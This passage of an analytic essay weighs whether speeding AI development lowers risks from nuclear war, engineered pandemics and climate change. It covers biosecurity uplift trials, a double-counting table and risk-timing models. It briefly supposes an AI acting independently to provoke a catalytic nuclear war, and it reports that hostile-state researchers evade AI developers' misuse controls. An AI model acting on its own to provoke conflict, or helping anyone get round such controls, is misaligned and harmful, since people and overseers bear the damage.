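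Diplomacy could benefit more. Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI inspectors might check a rival's weapons without revealing its other secrets, and that an AI arbiter trusted by both sides could enforce treaties that no human authority can enforce now. That would address the commitment problem directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building safeguards into computing hardware, which could assure other states that a country's AI work will not undermine their nuclear deterrents.

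Such tools need years of testing before rivals will trust them, and Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before the tools are ready. That seems right. AI will probably raise the risk of nuclear war in the years before advanced AI arrives, mostly through fear and hasty decisions. After it arrives, the risk could fall well below today's level if states have reliable ways to make agreements, or rise above it if one state tries to dominate the others.

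### Whether AI helps people make pathogens

The largest laboratory trial so far found that AI gave beginners little benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, with some safety filters turned off. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to finish.

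So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further through the work, and more of its members than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

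Bad advice from AI explains part of the weak result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having made the right choices in a planning step that required only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use an approach that could work. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29. Hands-on skill was therefore less of an obstacle than it had seemed. The 2026 models that the researchers tested also no longer made several of the mistakes.

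AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners, 47 of whom had a technical background, on eight sets of biology problems. Those who could use AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. AI models working alone often did better still. Answering questions is only one part of building a weapon, so this does not mean that AI makes a beginner four times as likely to build one.

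Current models are much stronger than those in either study. SecureBio, which tests AI for biological risks, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61 percent on a virology test on which experts average 21.6 percent. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only about three percentage points lower, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability. Turner (2026) warns in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that scores like these are not enough to estimate real-world risk.

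AI may increase biological risk more by helping experts than by helping beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 on written plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI agents matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on work that needed creativity. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of AI assistance for experts.

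An example shows why this gap matters. Suppose ten untrained people try to make a dangerous pathogen each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and one skilled group tries with a 1 in 100 chance. If AI made each untrained person four times as likely to succeed, it would add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk. Doubling the skilled group's chance would add 1 percentage point.

Some skilled people already appear to be misusing AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped five groups or individuals who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two cases involved experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful or contagious. Anthropic did not conclude that an attack was imminent, but it said that researchers associated with hostile states routinely evade its controls. In a separate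 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would be within three years.

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test, which AI had done by the time the institute published the survey. With stronger controls on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

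If AI also raises the risk of much larger attacks fivefold, the superforecasters' estimate for an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity rises from about 0.01 to 0.05 percent a year, or 0.7 percent over fourteen years. That is a serious increase, but such a pandemic would still be unlikely to come before advanced AI.

### Detection, vaccines and treatment

AI also helps people defend themselves against disease. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes AI's growing role in disease surveillance. Earlier detection is valuable only if governments act on it. In an early case of AI surveillance, software from the Canadian company BlueDot flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan later identified as Covid-19 on 31 December 2019, but local doctors had already noticed them, and the city did not lock down until 23 January.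 If cases double every four days, a delay of 23 days lets an outbreak grow about fiftyfold.

The best evidence on treatment also comes from Covid-19. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used an AI system to search for existing drugs that might work against the disease, and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib. In a later British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12 percent of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. The benefit was modest, but doctors could use the drug quickly because regulators already knew its safety record.

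AI can help choose vaccine targets and predict how a virus will mutate, but it may save less time on vaccines than its speed at design suggests. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so faster design alone would have brought the vaccine forward by only a few days.

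Before advanced AI arrives, attackers may benefit sooner than defenders, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defence needs factories, trials and public cooperation. Advanced AI could reverse this by running much of the medical research and manufacturing itself. The outcome also depends on who can use the systems. People who download an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. If such models could guide someone through a whole attack, engineered pandemics would remain a state risk (one that accumulates over time) unless defences could contain almost any outbreak.

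### Data-centre electricity and climate change

The effect on climate change is easier to measure. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours. At the current world average of roughly 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating this extra electricity for AI would emit about 170 million tonnes a year, less than half a percent of global energy emissions. If it all came from coal, the share would be about 1 percent.

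AI could cut emissions by more than it adds, but the cuts are much less certain. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent, for instance by making factories, vehicles and buildings more efficient. That is well over a billion tonnes, several times the extra emissions from AI data centres. But the agency saw nothing that would ensure such wide use, and people may spend the money they save on other things that use energy.

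Measured savings come from much smaller projects. Google reported in 2016 that an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 percent. In 2023 Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts to change the altitude of 70 test flights and reduced their contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that aircraft leave behind, by 54 percent. These results show the methods can work, but nobody has measured whether AI has reduced emissions overall.

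In either case, the effect on warming before advanced AI arrives is tiny. The world warms by roughly 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Ten years of the extra data-centre emissions would add less than a thousandth of a degree, and ten years of the projected savings would avoid less than a hundredth. AI's electricity use can strain local grids and raise prices, but it does not noticeably change the chance of a climate catastrophe.

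Advanced AI could have a much larger effect on climate change. It might make clean energy or carbon removal far cheaper, or speed up economic growth so much that energy use rises faster than the supply of clean energy. Climate risk builds up slowly, so most of it comes after advanced AI arrives.

### Double counting

When AI contributes to another catastrophe, it is unclear which danger the deaths should be counted under. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats nuclear instability as one of the catastrophic risks from AI, but the specialists Williams and colleagues surveyed estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from any cause. Adding an estimate of AI risk that includes nuclear instability to an estimate of the risk of nuclear war from any cause counts some wars twice.

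*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) suggests a more extreme case, in which an AI system acting independently could start a "catalytic war", an old term for a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes. This would be both a nuclear war and an AI disaster.

Suppose the nuclear hazard is 0.5 percent a year, and half of it is linked to AI, meaning that those wars would not happen without AI progress. Suppose AI also poses a hazard of 0.4 percent a year through routes other than nuclear war. The true total is 0.9 percent a year. The table shows what happens when an analyst counts the linked 0.25 percent in different places.

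| Where the linked half goes | Nuclear war, per year | AI, per year | Sum, per year | Implied chance over 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.5 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.9 percent | 11.8 percent |
| AI | 0.25 percent | 0.65 percent | 0.9 percent | 11.8 percent |
| Both | 0.5 percent | 0.65 percent | 1.15 percent | 14.9 percent |
| Neither | 0.25 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.65 percent | 8.7 percent |

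If the AI-linked half of nuclear risk counts as nuclear, nuclear war is the larger danger. If it counts as AI risk, AI is more than twice as large a danger as nuclear war. The two rows differ only in how they classify that half. Counting it under both overstates the total by more than a quarter. Nuclear specialists and AI researchers could also easily leave it out if each group assumes the other is covering it. The safest method is to list AI-linked nuclear war separately and add it once.

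The same problem affects pandemics. Williams suggests that some experts in the 2022 tournament may have counted AI-released pathogens as biological risks. The superforecasters' totals show no clear sign of double counting, since their median estimates for separate catastrophes add up to about 8 percent by 2100, slightly less than their 9 percent for all causes. This is only a rough check, because the medians of separate forecasts do not have to add up to the median for all causes.

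When risks are linked, the benefits of different policies also overlap. In the example, a treaty that ended all AI-linked nuclear risk would remove 0.25 percentage points a year, and a policy that halved every kind of nuclear risk would also remove 0.25. Together they would remove only 0.375, because the second policy would halve only the risk that remained after the treaty.

For the pre-emption argument, the AI-linked half of the war risk belongs in the background hazard if the war would happen before advanced AI exists. It can't be counted the same way for the acceleration argument. If states might fight because they fear a rival's progress in AI, building AI faster could increase the hazard it is supposed to end.

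## The case for building AI sooner to escape other dangers

People who want AI sooner to escape other dangers disagree about whether the worst of these is engineered disease, nuclear war or climate change. They agree that the world without advanced AI is already unsafe, so waiting is also risky.

### A short future without AI

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that he expected a short and grim future if humanity never builds AI. He thought that synthetic biology would most likely kill everyone, and that if it didn't, economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates would impoverish the world. He put the chance of death or steep decline within a century at more than 50 percent without AI, and the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent.

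The two figures don't measure the same loss, because a society in decline can recover. They are also a poor guide to the risk of a short delay. A constant risk of 0.69 percent a year compounds to 50 percent over a century and about 7 percent over a ten-year delay. But Alexander expects these troubles to take a few generations to reach crisis level. If the annual risk starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, with the same 50 percent total over the century, the risk in the first ten years is only 0.7 percent. Alexander argues against never building AI, but he thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make it much safer without adding much risk of collapse.

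*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes a similar case. It treats indefinite stagnation, which would permanently remove most of what humanity could achieve, as an existential catastrophe. That fits Ord's definition only if the stagnation is permanent, since a thirty-year delay would leave almost all of the future intact.

In an essay he wrote soon after ChatGPT's release, Arturo Macías urges humanity to "recklessly gamble for resurrection" by building superhuman AI. A financial crisis or a drought cannot end civilisation by itself, he argues, but either could start a nuclear war that does. He had hoped that trade, education and closer ties between national elites would gradually make war pointless, as seemed to be happening from 1991 to the mid-2010s. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, and Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine. Macías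 concluded that people make too many political mistakes to be safe with nuclear weapons. He argues that a superhuman AI could govern better because it would have no nation or class of its own to favour.

That strategy is sensible for a company on the edge of bankruptcy, but humanity has far more to lose. The superforecasters' estimate implies about a 0.5 percent chance per decade of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. Even if the true risk is ten times higher, delaying AI by a decade would carry about a 5 percent chance of such a war, which most people would probably survive.

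### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom's version of the argument is more about the order of inventions than their speed. In a 2023 interview, he said he would like AI to arrive before any revolution in biotechnology. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, followed by molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and then AI, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. If AI comes first and that transition goes well, AI could manage the other two.

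Suppose synthetic biology and nanotechnology each carry a 5 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and AI carries 10 percent. If AI comes last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 81 percent. If AI comes first and removes the other risks, the chance is 90 percent.

This calculation assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If AI came last, safety researchers would have had longer to work on it. With the figures above, they would have to cut its risk from 10 percent to 0.3 percent to offset the risk from the other two technologies. If those two carried a combined risk of only 2 percent, cutting AI's risk to about 8 percent would be enough. The best order therefore depends on how dangerous the other technologies are, and nobody has good estimates for nanotechnology that hasn't been developed.

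It may also be impossible to build superintelligence before dangerous biotechnology arrives. AI already speeds up biological research, so hurrying AI would probably hurry synthetic biology as well.

Other transitions might also give governments practice for handling AI. If they learned to inspect laboratories and screen orders for synthetic DNA, they could use some of the same methods. But Beckstead's example of the 1918 influenza and nuclear weapons suggests that caution about one danger does not reliably make people cautious about others.

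### Betting on AI to solve climate change

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, applied the argument to climate change at a 2024 summit on AI and energy in Washington. He said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it was not organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back and still have the problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote the same year that achievements such as fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace.

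Building AI sooner to fight climate change would do the climate little harm, since data centres add so little to global emissions. But the existential risk from climate change is a poor reason to hurry. If Ord's 0.1 percent risk grows in proportion to time over the century, delaying advanced AI from 2040 to 2050 adds about 0.004 percentage points to that risk.

Ordinary climate damage is a better reason for building AI sooner. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds nearly 0.02°C of warming. If AI could end emissions at once, a ten-year delay would add almost 0.2°C. In practice, people would still have to replace power stations, vehicles and factories. Schmidt himself says the problem is that countries are badly organised, and better inventions would help with that only if they made clean energy so cheap that countries adopted it without much political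 effort.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

These versions mostly rely on intuition about how speed changes total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calculates the effect. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor who used to work at OpenAI.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ (delta) depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Some technologies raise the hazard, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and others lower it, such as vaccines. δ(A) is the net effect. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the area under the hazard curve, and the chance of never having an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). The model leaves out natural dangers, which probably have a hazard rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. The area is

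X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves. The first integral adds up the risk year by year, while the second adds it up by level of technology. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Doubling the speed of progress through a level therefore halves the risk at that level.

Suppose technology has to pass through two dangerous levels before it becomes safe. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year at level 1, which normally lasts 50 years, and 0.5 percent a year at level 2, which normally lasts 40 years.

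| Path | Years at level 1 | Years at level 2 | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 50 | 40 | 0.25 | 78 percent |
| Level 1 twice as fast | 25 | 40 | 0.225 | 80 percent |
| Level 2 twice as fast | 50 | 20 | 0.15 | 86 percent |
| Both twice as fast | 25 | 20 | 0.125 | 88 percent |
| Stuck at level 1 | Forever | 0 | Infinite | Zero |

If humanity passes through level 1 twice as fast, it reaches level 2, which is more dangerous, 25 years sooner. People alive at the time would see the yearly risk rise fivefold and might blame the faster progress. But total risk falls, because humanity spends less time at level 1 and had to pass through level 2 anyway.

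The result depends on caring about the distant future. The normal path reaches a cumulative risk of 0.25 within 90 years, while staying at level 1 takes 250 years to reach that risk, so staying is safer for the first 250 years. Someone who cares only about catastrophes in the next century would prefer to stay. Bostrom's person-affecting case for speed avoids this difficulty because it relies mainly on deaths from disease and ageing.

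The result also depends on technology eventually becoming safe. If the hazard stayed at 0.5 percent a year after humanity reached level 2, a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually, and faster progress could bring it sooner. The expected time until catastrophe is 1,000 years at level 1 but only 200 years at level 2.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one in a second model, where people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer.

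Here *A* is also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale and β is larger than α. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the gains on safety, *x* is one half and the hazard becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half what it was.

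Whether people make that choice depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. The model measures this with γ (gamma), where an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes *C*. If γ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 65 percent. Giving up 1 percent of their consumption then means giving up twice as many dollars, but it reduces their welfare by about 30 percent less. The life that a catastrophe would end has also become better, so richer people are willing to give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid one.

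Risk may therefore rise and then fall. At first, people are poor and adopt dangerous technologies as they arrive. Later they spend enough on safety to bring the hazard down. Economists call this upside-down U a Kuznets curve, and many think pollution follows one as countries industrialise. In the model, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving permanently only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports a value above 1.

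Faster growth reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. It may also lead people to take more care now, because those who expect a richer future have more to lose.

In the simulation, the risk of existential catastrophe is now about 0.1 percent a year and rises for about 25 more years before falling. The chance of permanent survival is about 65 percent. If all technology jumped forward by ten years today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, which is a large benefit to someone who counts all future generations. But if an AI project caused the jump and added a 1.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe, the added risk would cancel the gain.

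The simulation also implies very large spending on safety. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent, because the share that people consume halves about every 58 years. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or about a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work against smaller disasters. Low spending now is consistent with the model, in which the hazard keeps rising while people give up nothing and falls once they start making sacrifices. But nobody has yet seen a society sacrifice as much as the model requires.

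### Whether standing still is dangerous

If the annual hazard stays constant and above zero, humanity's chance of survival falls toward zero over time. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were set back this way enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

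The newer drafts focus on how fast technology should grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate is safer than permanent stagnation but may still be lower than today's, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in concluding from their finding that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

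A temporary pause does much less harm than permanent stagnation. Aschenbrenner warned in a 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. But in the later simulation, stopping all technological development for ten years at the current hazard rate would lower the chance of permanent survival by only about 0.65 percentage points.

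Humanity could survive even if technology stopped advancing permanently, because people could still dismantle weapons and negotiate treaties. If these efforts made an annual risk of 0.1 percent shrink by a hundredth each year, the yearly risks would never add up to more than 10 percent, and the chance of permanent survival would be about 90 percent. The model rules this out because it assumes that the risk depends only on technology, or on technology and how much people are willing to pay for safety.

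### When building the technology is the danger

The hazard so far has been state risk, which comes from living with a technology. Many people who fear AI worry more about the transition, when people first build a system they might not be able to control. For this transition risk, the effect of speed depends on whether working faster makes each step more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. If a given amount of progress happens twice as fast, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to total risk. The economist Charles Jones compares this case to Russian roulette, in which pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds of each pull. When ζ is 2, doubling the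 speed doubles total risk, and when ζ is 0.5, it cuts total risk by about 30 percent.

If ζ is above 1 and the world also faces state risk, some intermediate speed is safest. Suppose ζ is 2, state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and transition risk is 0.4 percent a year at normal speed. The table shows the approximate risk from progress that would normally take ten years.

| Speed | Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
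|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 5 | 0.5 percent | 8 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Normal | 10 | 1 percent | 4 percent | 5 percent |
| Half | 20 | 2 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| Quarter | 40 | 4 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |

More generally, let *s* be the yearly state risk and *c* the yearly transition risk at normal speed. At *g* times normal speed, the risk from each normal year's worth of progress is s/g + c·g^(ζ−1). This risk is lowest when g^ζ = s/(c(ζ − 1)).

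The forecasts imply a background hazard of at most about 0.1 percent a year. Someone who thinks AI carries a 10 percent risk spread over the next ten years puts the transition risk at about 1 percent a year. At these rates, the safest speed is about a third of the current one if ζ is 2 or 1.5. If ζ is 1.1, the current speed is safest, and if ζ is 1 or less, faster is always safer. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on ζ, which nobody has measured.

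For AI, ζ is probably above 1. When companies release new models faster, they have less time to find faults in each one before starting the next, and governments have less time to respond. But ζ may be closer to 1 because safety researchers learn from more capable models, so some of their work speeds up too.

Safety spending can make acceleration less dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society is paying to reduce risk, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 with the simulation's values. The result is this strong partly because one precaution can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory. AI developers likewise have to test each new model, though some defences against misuse would work for many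 models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this part of their work is far from a thorough study of transition risk.

Jones's own work on AI supports more caution. According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article sympathetic to building AI quickly, Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

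### Technologies that do not speed up together

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. In their example of how this can fail, the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. The danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while better policies independently divide it by (1 + t)². When *k* is 0.5, cumulative risk is 0.02, and humanity has a 98 percent chance of surviving permanently. When *k* is 1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

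Faster AI could easily speed up dangerous inventions more than the protections against them, because a company can train a new model in months but governments take years to negotiate a treaty. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* offers a possible reply: AI that can replace human labour will eventually drive most innovation, so stopping it would be like stopping technology itself, and pausing it now is like pausing electricity in 1880. If that is right, faster AI would speed up protective inventions too. The reply is more convincing about inventions than about laws, and about the years after advanced AI arrives than the years before. It also does not show that governments would adopt the protective inventions in time.

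The Kuznets curve assumes that society makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, but companies competing to build AI may not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this competition. In the model, when the market is large enough, companies race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster reverses above that market size.

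Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They cite the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary economic standards. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulation. In their model, technology becomes safer largely because richer societies regulate it more strictly.

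### Whether the time of perils will end

The argument for building AI sooner is strongest if the time-of-perils hypothesis is true. On this hypothesis, a few dangerous decades separate humanity from a very long and safe future, so getting through them quickly would be very valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to believe the hypothesis.

Thorstad's challenge matters because surviving this century is worth much less if risk stays high afterwards. Suppose each century of civilisation has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent, this equals the value of four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise it only to five, because the same risk would return in the next century. But if the risk fell to 0.1 percent per century from the next century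 on, removing this century's 20 percent risk would add 200 centuries' worth of value.

*Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils. But he was criticising Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which risk comes from consumption. If the worst risks come from new technology, rich people's desire to consume less and be safer is weaker evidence that those risks will fall.

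Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model is robust to this criticism, because in that model technology itself creates the risk. That is an improvement, but they still assume that spending on safety can outpace the dangers of new technology (β > α). If it cannot, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. The assumption is plausible for pandemics, because rich countries can build better surveillance and ventilation, but much less certain for AI, because nobody knows how much alignment research would be enough.

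Supporters of acceleration can reply that superintelligence itself would end the time of perils, however much people were willing to pay for safety. But to protect the distant future, the risk of catastrophe would have to keep falling. If AI reduced it tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year, and it stayed there, the chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 years would still be 63 percent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can ignore this problem, since a tenfold reduction would make those people much safer for the rest of their lives.

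### What alignment would leave unsolved

AI that obeys people can still help them hurt one another. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable, but Faster, Please! reports that he fears superintelligence would make new weapons of mass destruction cheap and widely available. He also fears that an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to gain lasting control.

Suppose aligned AI cut the background risk from 0.1 percent a year to 0.02 percent. If AI-designed weapons added 0.1 percent a year, the total would be 0.12 percent, higher than before. The argument for building AI sooner therefore works only if AI strengthens defence more than attack, or makes people less likely to fight.

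A single AI system, or a group of allied governments, could become powerful enough to stop all such misuse. This might work, but it would create the conditions for the permanent totalitarian regime that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Macías hopes to avoid this by making the AI impartial. But some company or government has to train it, and a rival nuclear power would have good reason to suspect that the AI favoured its makers. A state is unlikely to let a foreign AI govern it if it won't even accept inspectors in its missile bases.

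### Speeding up only protective technologies

Another way to reduce background hazards is differential technological development, which means developing defences faster without speeding up dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

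Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and advanced AI is fourteen years away and would remove the hazard entirely. Building AI five years sooner would avoid about 0.5 percentage points of risk. Defences that halved the hazard now would avoid about 0.7 points over the fourteen years, without shortening the time for AI safety research. In practice, defences take years to build and might reduce the hazard by less than half, but AI would also need time to reduce the hazard after it arrived.

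The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, similarly treats risk as a balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, so that the mix of innovation matters more than its overall speed. For biology, Leigh would slow dangerous capability by screening DNA orders and securing laboratories, and build up defences through rapid diagnostics, adaptable vaccines and stockpiles. He cites the January 2026 draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as showing that faster growth can raise or lower risk, depending on how it affects protection.

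Markets will not produce this mix by themselves. A company can sell a more capable AI model, but most of the benefit of a safer world goes to people who never pay for it, including the company's competitors. Defensive research can also help attackers, since better models of how viruses work improve both vaccines and pathogens. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could keep useful and dangerous technologies apart for long. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that even a few years' head start for protective technologies could still be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon.

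### Whether narrower AI would protect enough

Humanity could use AI for protection without building superintelligence. Software already searches for outbreaks and for existing drugs that might treat new diseases, and similar tools could help inspectors verify treaties. The argument for acceleration depends on how much safety advanced AI would add beyond that. If narrower systems and other defences removed 60 percent of a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, bringing advanced AI forward by a year would avoid at most 0.04 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1.

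Some protective measures don't require AI. Macías suggests spreading out industry so that cities are less important targets, and making artificial food that could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. He thinks AI could speed up this work even if nobody builds AGI.

Narrower AI might not predict a danger that nobody has thought to look for, and it could not run a whole programme of medical research and manufacturing. It is also hard to keep narrow systems separate from general ones, because companies can often use a general model for a specialised job. A system that models viruses well enough to design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Nuclear war is probably the hardest danger for narrower AI to reduce, since better tools cannot make hostile governments trust each other. But superintelligence might not solve that problem either, and a race to build it could make governments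 more hostile before it had a chance to help.

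## How long to wait when both waiting and building are dangerous

People who want advanced AI eventually still have to decide when to build it. Waiting a year gives safety researchers more time to prepare, but it also exposes the world to war and disease for another year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model deals with the speed of technology in general. A simpler approach is to work out which launch date for the first superintelligence gives humanity the best chance.

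### Binder's model

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this kind that Binder published in 2021. Let *d* be the background hazard, and let *r* be the chance that a superintelligence launched at time *t* causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity succeeds if it survives until *t* and the launch then goes well. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all other existential danger, so the chance of overall success is

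V(t) = e^(−dt) · (1 − r(t)).

Suppose safety research makes *r* shrink at a steady rate *k*, so that r(t) = r₀e^(−kt), where r₀ is the risk of launching today. The best date is where the slope of V is zero, and the slope is

dV/dt = e^(−dt) · [k·r − d·(1 − r)].

The first term in the brackets is the AI risk that another year of research would remove. The second is the chance that some other catastrophe, during that year, destroys a future that would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as the first term is larger. The two are equal when

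r = d/(d + k).

With *d* at 0.1 percent a year and *k* at 10 percent, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that takes about 30 years. Launching today would have an 80 percent chance of success. Waiting 30 years gives humanity a 97 percent chance of avoiding other catastrophes and then a 99 percent chance of a safe launch, or about 96 percent overall.

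Most of that gain comes early. Waiting ten years raises the chance of success to about 92 percent, and waiting twenty raises it to 95. Waiting fifty years, far too long by this formula, still gives a 95 percent chance. On these numbers, the model therefore strongly supports waiting a decade but gives little reason to wait exactly thirty years.

The table shows the best date for other values, always starting from an AI risk of 20 percent.

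| Background hazard, per year | Safety progress, per year | AI risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 53 years | 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 4.8 percent | 72 years | 89 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent | 30 years | 96 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 50 percent | 0.2 percent | 9 years | 99 percent |
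| 1 percent | 2 percent | 20 percent | None | 80 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent | 8 years | 84 percent |
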